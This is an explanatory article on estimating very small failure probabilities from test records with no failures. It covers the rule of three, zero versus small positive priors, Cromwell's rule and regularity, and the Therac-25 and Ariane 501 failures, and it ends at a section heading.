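# Estimating rare failures when tests show none: zero priors, near-zero priors and belief functions

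## What a record of tests without failures tells you

Statisticians and safety engineers have long had to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has yet observed, such as when a reactor's shutdown software passes every test or a surgeon completes a long series of operations without a serious accident. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, call this a "zero-numerator problem" because the observed failure rate is a fraction with zero on top. Zero failures in 3,000 tests is good evidence that failures are rare, but it does not show that they are impossible. An assessor's estimate of how rare they are should depend partly on what the assessor believed before the tests began.

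### The likelihood of a clean record

A trial is one occasion on which the system has to do its job and either succeeds or fails. *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (Littlewood and Wright, 1996) uses the example of protection software for a nuclear reactor. In that example, a trial is a demand, meaning an event in the plant that should make the software shut the reactor down. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen trial. Nuclear engineers call it the probability of failure on demand.

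The probability p measures how often a program's inputs trigger a fault. It is a probability because nobody can predict those inputs in detail. The program itself does not fail at random, since a program with a bug fails every time it meets the input that triggers the bug. Butler and Finelli (1993) acknowledge in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out and that, taken by itself, it is either correct or incorrect.

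If the system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes with probability 1 − p. If the trials are also independent, so that the result of one does not alter the chances on the next, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of n passes in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

Statisticians call this expression the likelihood of the clean record when they hold the record fixed and let p vary. It rests on the assumptions that p is constant, the trials are independent and the trials resemble real use. Any of these may be false in practice.

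Suppose a system has gone through 3,000 independent trials with no failures. The likelihood of that record at several values of p is as follows.

| Failure probability p | Chance of 3,000 passes in a row |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | about 8 in 10^14 |
| 0.001 | 5.0% |
| 0.0001 | 74.1% |
| 0.00001 | 97.0% |
| 0.000001 | 99.7% |
| 0 | 100% |

A record of 3,000 trials without a failure almost rules out a failure rate of one in a hundred. A system that fails once in a thousand trials is unlikely, though possible, to produce such a record. Below a rate of one in 100,000, the probability of seeing no failures barely changes, so the record provides almost no help in distinguishing a system that fails once in a million uses from one that never fails.

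### The rule of three

One way to turn the table into a single number is to look for the largest p that the clean record does not make too surprising. By convention "too surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 this is 0.000998. The bound is close to 3/n, here 0.001, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of (1 − p)^n is very nearly −np. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to a medical readership in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 trials it gives 15%, where the exact figure is 14% (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

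Eypasch and his co-authors, surgeons and statisticians in Cologne, worried about claims of zero complications in keyhole surgery. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and applied the rule to each. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series. They also warned that a small series has a high bound because it holds little information, which isn't evidence that the operation is more dangerous in that hospital.

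The 95% means that, whatever the true p is, the procedure sets the bound too low in at most 5% of repetitions. Suppose the true p is 0.0011, a little above the bound of 0.001 that an assessor computes after 3,000 trials without a failure. The system gets through 3,000 trials without failing 3.7% of the time, and the assessor's bound is then too low. The rest of the time at least one failure occurs, and the assessor, using the formula for that number of failures, reports a higher bound that covers the true p. This guarantee does not give the probability of different values of p after a particular record. Concluding from 3,000 clean trials that there is a 95% probability that p lies below 0.001 is therefore a second misreading, more common than the first and harder to correct.

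The probability that a system's p lies below its 95% bound can be far lower than 95%. Suppose 999,000 systems have p = 0.002, another 1,000 have p = 0.0001, and each goes through 3,000 trials. About 2,461 systems from the first group and 741 from the second pass every trial. All 3,202 of these systems have a 95% bound of 0.001, but only the 741 have a p below it, so a system chosen at random from the 3,202 has a 23% probability of being below its bound.

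With a different starting population, the answer could have been 99.9%. Winkler and his co-authors note that the bound and the probability nearly agree in the special case where the assessor starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Few people who know anything about a system would start there, since it means giving even odds that the system fails more than half the time.

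### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The count above is an instance of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. For two hypotheses about the system, A and B,

posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the test results, and the posterior odds are the odds after them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true.

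From the table, the clean record has probability 0.741 if p = 0.0001 and 0.0497 if p = 0.001, so the likelihood ratio is 14.9 for the lower value. An assessor who started at even odds should now hold odds of 14.9 to 1 for the lower value, which leaves a 6% probability that p is 0.001. An assessor who started 90% sure that p was 0.001 multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 14.9 and ends up 38% sure. One who started 99% sure is still 87% sure. All three agree on how strong the evidence is, but they reach different conclusions because they started with different odds and 3,000 trials are too few to bring them together.

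### How large p could be, and whether the next trials will pass

When a system has a clean record, a regulator who has to check it against a limit wants to know how large the failure probability p could be, while an operator who is about to use it m more times wants to know the chance that all m uses go well.

If the operator knew p, the chance that the next m trials all pass would be (1 − p)^m, which falls quickly as m grows. A system with p = 0.0001 has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials and a 5% chance of passing 30,000. Since the operator doesn't know p, they have to average (1 − p)^m over its possible values, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the assessor who began at even odds, the chance that the next 3,000 trials all pass is 0.063 × 0.0497 + 0.937 × 0.741, or about 70%.

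For a single further trial, the probability of failure is just the posterior mean of p, which is 0.000157 for this assessor. Putting that mean into (1 − p)^m understates the chance that a long run will have no failures. For 3,000 trials, it gives 63% instead of 70%. A system with p = 0.001 would fail three times on average in such a run, and all three failures contribute to the mean, although one is enough to spoil the run. This is why Winkler and colleagues want analysts to keep the whole posterior distribution when they plan further trials.

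They also show how an upper bound can mislead when used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test catches 99.9% of cases. The chance that Casey was ill therefore depended on the test's false-positive rate, but there had been no false positives up to then.

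Using the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, as the false-positive rate gives a probability of about 2% that the child had the disorder. Using the observed rate of zero makes the disorder certain. The authors consulted medical experts to set a prior and combined it with the 13,000 negatives. This gave a posterior mean of 1 in 14,000 for the false-positive rate, and a probability of 5.3% that the child had the disorder. A high estimate of the false-positive rate makes the disorder seem less likely, even though such an estimate looks cautious. For an operator who wants to avoid failures, a high estimate of p is the safer error, but which error is safer depends on the decision and has to be checked each time.

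### Two different zeros

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a prior of zero never changes, because zero multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is zero. An assessor judging a system can assign a prior of zero in two places, with opposite effects.

Suppose the assessor gives zero prior probability to the claim that the system has a serious failure rate, say p of 0.001 or more. No test result can then change that probability. The assessor would rule out a serious failure rate after 3,000 trials without a failure, after no trials, and even after many failures, which the assessor would have to attribute to extraordinary bad luck with a good system.

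If the assessor gives zero prior probability to the claim that the system never fails (p = 0), no record of tests without failures, however long, can raise that probability. The assessor may come to think p is very small, but must still believe that the system will fail if it runs for long enough. People often make this assumption without noticing, because any prior that spreads its probability smoothly over the values from 0 to 1 gives zero probability to the single point p = 0.

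The worked update considered only p = 0.001 and p = 0.0001, which gave p = 0.01 and p = 0 zero prior probability. Leaving out p = 0.01 does little harm with this record, because 3,000 clean trials would have made that value very improbable unless its prior was overwhelming. Leaving out p = 0 matters more. The clean record is only 1.35 times as probable for a system that never fails as for one with p = 0.0001, so the tests barely change the assessor's opinion about whether the system is perfect. That opinion can dominate forecasts over a long working life.

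### Why testing alone cannot establish a very small p

The likelihoods in the table barely differ among the smallest values of p, so when the required p is tiny, it is hard to show by testing that a system meets it. Littlewood and Wright report a 1993 result by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini that, on reasonably plausible assumptions, a system that has run for x hours of representative testing without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another x hours without failing.

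The same thing happens with trials. If every value of p is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next m trials all pass after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean trials, that is 50% for the next 3,000 and 9% for the next 30,000. A stronger prior gives a higher chance, such as the 70% above, but the increase comes from the prior. Littlewood and Wright regard the limit as intrinsic and do not expect better statistical models to remove it.

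In civil aviation, the required failure rate can be far lower than tests can demonstrate. The target for fly-by-wire systems, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, is a failure probability of 10^-9 per hour, or an average of one failure every billion hours (about 114,000 years). Engineers testing one copy would need three billion hours without a failure (about 342,000 years) to bring the 95% upper bound down to that target.

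Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated the expected wait for one failure at a target ten times as strict, 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. It was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies tested in parallel. In their experience, such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies at once.

They then examined engineers' proposed ways around the problem. One was to find and fix bugs, measure how the failure rate fell, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but the expected time to find the 23rd bug was 340,000 years. Across six such programs, the expected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

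Redundancy can make failures much rarer if separately written versions of a program fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version and a voting device takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in 10^12. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also could not confirm independence at the required level. If joint failures occurred at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal none, and that rate would still be a hundred times too high for an aircraft.

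These figures apply to systems that process many inputs every second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same flight target falls to 1.32 years. They did not cover such systems further, and cautioned that slow systems usually take longer to run and that somebody has to check whether each answer was right. Two decades later, Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

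The two positions are compatible, because whether testing is feasible depends on the target failure probability per trial and how long each trial takes. A 95% bound of 0.0001 requires 30,000 trials without a failure, which take three weeks at one trial a minute. At the same pace, a bound of 10^-9 takes 5,700 years.

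## Decide whether serious failure gets a prior of zero or a small positive one

No practical test programme can demonstrate a failure probability of 10^-9, so designers who claim that figure rely on an argument about how they built the system. Before any tests, an assessor has to decide how probable it is that the argument is wrong and the system fails far more often than claimed. A prior of zero and a prior of one in a million give nearly the same forecasts for as long as the tests keep passing. If the system starts to fail, only the positive prior can lead the assessor to conclude that the argument was wrong.

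### Why a zero never moves

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a prior of zero stays at zero as long as the likelihood ratio is finite. The full formula also shows what happens when it isn't. Let D be the designers' claim, R the rival hypothesis that the system fails much more often, and E the test results. If D and R are the only hypotheses, Bayes' theorem gives

P(R | E) = P(E | R) P(R) / [P(E | R) P(R) + P(E | D) P(D)],

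where P(R | E) is the probability of R given E. An assessor who sets P(R) to 0 has to set P(D) to 1. The top of the fraction is then 0 and the bottom is P(E | D). As long as D gives the evidence any positive probability at all, the answer is 0. Bringing in more hypotheses doesn't change this, because the probability that R and E are both true can't exceed the probability that R is true.

If D gives the evidence a probability of exactly 0, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 0, and 0/0 is undefined. Suppose the designers claim that p is exactly 0, the assessor is certain that they are right, and the system then fails once. The assessor cannot use Bayes' theorem to update that belief.

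An assessor in that position at least knows that something has gone wrong. Certainty that p = 10^-9 is harder to dislodge, because every finite record has a positive probability under that hypothesis. Even 3,000 failures in a row have a probability of 10^-27,000.

### Zero against one in a million

Suppose the designers claim p = 10^-9 and the only alternative is p = 0.001. Two assessors, Anna and Ben, watch the same tests. Anna gives the alternative a prior of 0, and Ben gives it 10^-6. The system passes 3,000 trials, then fails the next two.

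| Stage | Anna: probability that p = 0.001 | Ben: probability that p = 0.001 | Anna: chance that the next trial fails | Ben: chance that the next trial fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing | 0 | 0.0001% | 1 in 10^9 | 2 in 10^9 |
| After 3,000 passes | 0 | 0.000005% | 1 in 10^9 | 1.05 in 10^9 |
| After one failure | 0 | 4.7% | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 21,000 |
| After a second failure | 0 | 99.998% | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 1,000 |

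Before testing, Anna puts the chance of 3,000 straight passes at 99.9997% and Ben puts it at 99.9996%. All 3,000 tests then pass. This result is less than one part in a million more probable under Anna's prior than under Ben's, so nobody could use it to decide whose prior is better.

The failure on trial 3,001 is a million times as probable if p = 0.001 as it is if p = 10^-9. Just before it, Ben's odds on the rival have fallen to about 5 in 100 million. The failure raises them to about 1 to 20, a probability of 4.7%. The second failure multiplies the odds by a million again, which makes Ben nearly certain of the rival, while Anna still expects one failure in a billion trials.

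Ben's caution does little harm if the first failure was a fluke, because another 3,000 passes would bring his probability for the rival back down to 0.25%. The exact size of his prior also matters little if failures during testing do little damage. With a prior of 10^-12, he would need one more failure to become equally alarmed, because each failure multiplies the rival's odds by a million. If a failure means a damaged reactor, though, needing one more is a serious drawback, and even a positive prior can be too small to be useful.

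Ben also gives a prior of zero to every value of p except two. The values he rules out include some near 1 in 3,000, which would fit one failure in 3,001 trials better than either of his two. If he included them, he would react more strongly to the first failure.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice that no claim about the world should get a prior probability of exactly 0 or 1. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, in which he begged its members to consider that they might be mistaken. Lindley thought even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese should get a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because with a prior of zero you would still reject it after many astronauts came home with samples of cheese. He made an exception for statements that are true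 or false by logic alone, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

*Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a second argument for the rule. A person who starts out less than certain can't become completely certain after any finite number of observations, if each observation had some chance of occurring under every hypothesis. So Anna must have assumed her zero before she looked at any evidence, because past experience with similar systems, however extensive, couldn't have produced it.

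The rule is easy to break by accident, because leaving a kind of failure out of the list of hypotheses implicitly gives it a prior of zero. Belief functions, an alternative to ordinary probabilities, have the same problem, because a claim with zero plausibility stays at zero when the analyst combines it with further evidence.

### The dispute over regularity

Philosophers discuss a more general requirement, called regularity, that a rational person give positive probability to everything that is possible. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended it in 1980. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) covers their arguments and the replies to them.

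Lewis objected that a person who gives a possible claim a probability of zero will refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. He also wanted people to be able to learn anything that might turn out to be true, but the usual formula doesn't allow this when the thing learned had a prior of zero. Skyrms added an argument from betting. If your probability for a claim is zero, then zero is a fair price for a bet on it, so you should be content to give such bets away, even though you could lose by doing so and couldn't gain.

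Easwaran answers the first two arguments by rejecting the usual formula, which defines the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. In other theories, such as Karl Popper's, the probability of A given B is basic and can have a value even when B has probability zero. A claim's probability can then rise from zero, provided the person learns something else whose probability was also zero.

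This is a good reply in general, but it doesn't help Anna. She gave a failure on any trial a probability of one in a billion, which isn't zero, so her probability for the rival doesn't change under Popper's theory either. The reply would help an assessor who was certain that p is exactly 0, since a failure would then have had probability zero. Popper's theory would let that assessor decide in advance what to believe if a failure occurred. In practice this means keeping a second set of beliefs in reserve, when a small positive prior would have served the same purpose.

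Easwaran denies that a person must think a bet fair when its price exactly matches their probability. Someone with a probability of zero can refuse to give the bet away because they might lose. But they would still sell it for any positive price, so an insurer with Anna's prior on serious failure would sell unlimited cover against the rival hypothesis for a penny.

The main case against regularity comes from infinite sets of possibilities. Suppose the centre of a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. It lands within a strip one-thousandth as wide as the board, around the vertical line through the middle, with a probability of about one in a thousand. The probability that it lands exactly on the line must be smaller than that, and smaller than the probability for every narrower strip. No ordinary positive number is small enough, even though the dart could land on the line.

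Lewis and Skyrms proposed using infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to define such numbers rigorously. Timothy Williamson argued that they don't work for a fair coin tossed forever. Every toss lands heads only if the first toss and all the later ones do, so this should be half as probable as heads on every toss from the second on. But the tosses from the second on are also an endless sequence, just like the original, so the two outcomes should be equally probable. Their probability must then be zero, because only zero equals half of itself. Critics have disputed whether the two outcomes must have the same probability.

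In *Staying Regular?*, Alan Hájek describes an arms race in which the defender of regularity adds smaller numbers and the opponent replies with a larger set of possibilities, such as the landing points of a dart thrown at a line that contains infinitesimal distances. He credits Alexander Pruss with a proof that the opponent can always win within anything resembling standard probability theory. Hájek sees this as bad news for that theory. Elsewhere he complains that its formula for conditional probability gives no answer in some cases where the answer is plain. The probability that the dart landed on a certain point, given that it landed there, is obviously 1, but the formula gives 0/0.

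Very little of this affects the choice between Anna and Ben. A series of 3,000 passes and failures has 2^3000 possible outcomes, which is a finite number, so an assessor can give each one an ordinary positive probability. The same goes for any finite list of hypotheses about p. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) accepts that the endless coin tosses and ideal darts don't come up in scientific practice. He thinks some problems with zero probabilities do, but argues that classical probability can deal with them if one chooses a distribution that is regular enough for the purpose.

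A smooth prior over p has a mild form of the dart problem. It gives every exact value a probability of zero, including p = 0, so it rules out perfection. This is harmless for serious failure, because an assessor wants to know whether p is above a threshold such as 0.0005, and ranges of values still have positive probability.

Infinitesimal priors are no use to an engineer either. If Ben's prior for p = 0.001 had been infinitesimal, two failures would have multiplied his odds by a trillion and left them infinitesimal. Easwaran makes this point in general terms against Lewis and Skyrms, whose preferred replacement for a zero prior is just as hard for evidence to overcome. Ben needs an ordinary positive prior, large enough that a realistic amount of evidence could make p = 0.001 probable.

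One of Hájek's other examples does carry over to engineering. He imagines a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on one exact point. The ticket's expected value is zero, the same as having no ticket, but he thinks having it is plainly better. An engineering equivalent is a mechanical lock that prevents an overdose if the software goes wrong. An assessor with a zero prior on such a fault will calculate that the lock prevents no harm, and will reject it if it costs anything.

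### How small is too small

Cromwell's rule doesn't give a number for the prior, and Lindley's one in a million was only an illustration. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a way to find one. The paper is about the safety of particle colliders, but its method applies to any very small probability estimate that rests on an argument.

If X is the event to be avoided and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, then

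P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The designers' figure is P(X | A), the chance of failure if their argument holds, but the assessor wants P(X), the overall chance of failure. P(X) also includes failures that occur when the argument is unsound, so it is at least the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the chance of failure if it is. Improving the designers' figure can't lower P(X) below that product.

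Suppose the designers claim 10^-9, one such argument in a thousand is wrong, and the system fails with probability 0.001 per trial when the argument is wrong. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6.

The overall chance of failure is about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the designers improved their claim to 10^-12, or declared failure impossible, the total would still be about one in a million. Ord and colleagues note that when experts call something impossible, they have shown at most that P(X | A), the chance of failure if their argument is sound, is 0.

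By this reasoning, Ben's prior was also too small. If one argument in a thousand is wrong, and a wrong argument means p = 0.001, his prior for p = 0.001 should have been one in a thousand. With that prior, a single failure after the 3,000 passes would have raised the probability that p = 0.001 to 98%.

How far the tests can lower the overall chance of failure depends on p, the chance of failure per trial if the argument is wrong. If p = 0.001, 3,000 passes reduce the overall chance of failure on the next trial from 10^-6 to about 5 × 10^-8, which is still some fifty times the designers' figure. If p = 0.00001, the same 3,000 passes reduce it only from 1.10 × 10^-8 to 1.07 × 10^-8. The tests would probably miss a fault that causes failures so rarely, but it would still account for most of the estimate.

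To estimate how often such arguments are wrong, Ord and his co-authors look first at retracted papers. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly in rounding or copying. They guess that a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations isn't unreasonable for risk analysts, based on evidence that hospital staff got the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of drug administrations.

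These figures make one in a thousand a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an argument with no special protection against error is unsound, and they make one in a billion very hard to defend. They are indirect evidence, because none of them counts failed safety arguments. Many errors in published papers don't change the conclusion, and some unsound arguments are never retracted because they get too little attention.

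An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the particular case or in the theory behind the model. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of the model. The designers at Los Alamos understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently is also a model failure.

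Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State, put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year. *Probing the Improbable* counts about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, over a million times the bound.

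That analysis relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but it overlooked that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk below 10^-12 per year, lower than the original bound. The conclusion held up despite the flawed argument, so the second factor in the floor, the chance of failure if the argument is wrong, may be very small. It is also the harder of the two factors to estimate.

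Physicists have claimed probabilities far below 10^-9. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If the reasoning behind that figure has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the overall probability can be that low only if disaster occurs in fewer than one in 10^36 of the cases where the reasoning is wrong.

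Doubt about an argument can as easily lower an estimate near the middle of the scale as raise it, but it can raise an estimate of 10^-9 far more than it can lower it. The method still allows very small numbers where the second factor is tiny too, as with the odds of winning a lottery. If the organisers have made a mistake about their machine, the mistake is no more likely to favour your ticket than anybody else's. An unsuspected bug in protection software, however, makes failure specifically more likely.

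Ord and his co-authors also apply the method to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the report's 10^-9 should stand, the estimate would still be about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure.

The floor is lower if the designers have a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If the two arguments are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If the system fails with probability 0.001 when both are wrong, the second term falls to 10^-9, the same size as the original claim. The main difficulty is establishing independence, since two arguments by the same team about the same specification may well be wrong together.

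### The Therac-25

The engineers in the following two cases didn't do a formal Bayesian analysis, so nobody can say whether they gave a software fault a probability of zero or a very small one. But their assumptions ruled out in advance the explanation that turned out to be right, much as a zero prior would have.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six people between 1985 and 1987. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software. In a 1983 fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through its possible causes, AECL gave a probability of 10^-11 to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10^-9 to it selecting the wrong mode. AECL justified neither number and left any remaining programming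 errors out of the analysis.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer, AECL, modified the machines and in September 1985 told users that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Such an improvement is possible only if the engineers have found and removed practically every source of the hazard. If faults they didn't know about had contributed just 1% of the hazard rate, removing every other source would have reduced it by a factor of only 100.

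That December, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered her chemotherapy and x-rayed her heating pad, but neither explained the burn. They wrote to AECL, whose technical support supervisor replied with two pages of technical reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage. He added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their medical physicist later wrote that they hadn't believed the machine could have malfunctioned, given the claimed improvement in safety.

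A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate of up to about 6 overdosed patients in 1,000. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons, corrected it quickly and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that indicated an underdose. She resumed the treatment. The patient, who should have had 180 rads, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months later.

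AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the company suggested that an electric shock had caused the injury. The centre put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second patient, who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. It appeared only when somebody edited the prescription quickly, as a practised operator would. The program could finish reading the prescription before she had finished changing it, and then set one part of the machine for the new mode and another for the old one. AECL couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained how fast they had to type. A day of tests by slower typists was therefore almost as likely to pass with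 the bug present as without it, so passing was little evidence that the bug was absent.

The hospitals had incomplete evidence as well as a bad prior. AECL's staff told the Tyler physicist that they knew of no overdoses, although Leveson and Turner consider it certain that the company knew of at least the one in Hamilton. A better prior wouldn't have supplied the missing evidence, but it might have led the hospitals to keep the machine out of use while they investigated.

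In a later safety analysis, AECL gave software events a generic failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, which it justified by the software's past performance. In *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to their article, the same two authors object that using a single rate for every kind of software error is like using a single rate for every kind of fault in a car. They were more favourable to AECL's decision to add hardware interlocks for scanning and energy selection, which didn't depend on that rate being right. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers were still too confident in software, and that software often controls even the remaining hardware backups.

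### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. They ran identical software, practically unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One calculation, which served no purpose after lift-off on the new rocket, produced a number too large for the program to convert to the required format, and the error caused both units to shut down.

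The engineers identified seven variables that might cause an error of this kind and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer and partly because they reasoned that those values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Their reasoning was wrong for one of the three. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which differed from Ariane 4's, and concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

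Even so, the error alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error because the designers had in mind random hardware failures, which a spare unit can cover. A spare doesn't help with a programming mistake, because it runs the same program. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board attributed the design to a view that software "should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault". On that view an error message is always evidence of broken hardware, so messages that should have raised suspicion of the software led the system to switch off two healthy units.

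The Board preferred to assume that software is faulty until engineers have demonstrated that it is correct using the best current methods. It expected that good evidence could overturn this assumption, so its rule is closer to a substantial positive prior on a fault than to a probability of exactly 1, which evidence could no more change than it could Anna's zero. The Board left open how much evidence is enough.

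## Choose a prior over the failure rate, with or without weight on zero

To work out how much evidence is enough, an assessor needs a prior over every possible value of p, not just the two Ben considered. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a smooth curve set by two numbers. After tests with no failures, one of those numbers almost completely determines the estimate. A smooth curve gives zero probability to a system that never fails, so an assessor who thinks the system might never fail has to assign that possibility its own probability.

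### The beta family

A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

for p between 0 and 1, where a and b are positive. Its mean is a/(a + b). If a and b are both 1, the curve is flat and every value of p is equally likely. If a is below 1, the curve rises without limit as p approaches 0.

Statisticians like this family because it makes Bayes' theorem easy to apply. Multiplying the density by the likelihood of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, gives p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1), which is the density of Beta(a, b + n). The posterior mean of p, which is also the probability that the next trial fails, is therefore

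a/(a + b + n).

If the system fails *r* times in *n* trials, the posterior mean is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The prior has the same effect as observing *a* failures and *b* passes before the tests.

The table shows what four priors give after 3,000 trials without a failure. The upper bound is the value that p falls below with 95% posterior probability.

| Prior | Posterior mean of p | 95% upper bound on p |
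| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 3.3 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1.7 × 10^-4 | 6.4 × 10^-4 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 3.3 × 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-6 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Harold Jeffreys's rule for choosing priors gives equivalent results however the analyst expresses the unknown quantity, for example as p or as the square root of p. For pass-or-fail trials, the rule produces a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

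The last prior is named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), and the area under that curve is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. The posterior is a proper distribution once the tests include at least one pass and one failure, but if every test passes, the area under it is still infinite. The zeros in the table are the limits as a and b approach 0. An assessor who reports those zeros breaks Cromwell's rule by claiming that 3,000 tests proved failure impossible.

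### Why the estimate is proportional to a

When n is much larger than a and b, the posterior mean is close to a/n. Halving a therefore halves the estimate, and further testing doesn't change that ratio as long as the system keeps passing. The value of b matters only if it is comparable to n. Starting from the uniform prior, raising b from 1 to 100 lowers the estimate by about 3%.

A single failure makes the estimate much less sensitive to a. After 3,000 passes, the estimate from the uniform prior is 100 times the estimate from Beta(0.01, 1). If the next trial fails, the estimates become 6.7 × 10^-4 and 3.4 × 10^-4, and the ratio drops to about 2. With no failures, the numerator of each estimate is just a, which is 1 for the uniform prior and 0.01 for the other. The failure adds 1 to both numerators, making them 2 and 1.01.

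Setting a = 0.01 is a strong assumption that failures are extremely rare. When b = 1, the prior probability that p lies below x is x^a, so Beta(0.01, 1) gives an 81% probability that p is below 10^-9 before any testing, and a 10% probability that it is below 10^-100. The 3,000 passes raise the 81% only to 89%, so the optimistic result in the third row of the table comes mostly from the prior.

The 95% upper bound in that row is lower than the mean. This is because nearly all of the posterior probability is on extremely small values of p, while the mean comes almost entirely from the few per cent on much larger values. Quoting the bound as a cautious figure would understate the chance that the next trial fails by a factor of three.

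### The dispute over a standard choice

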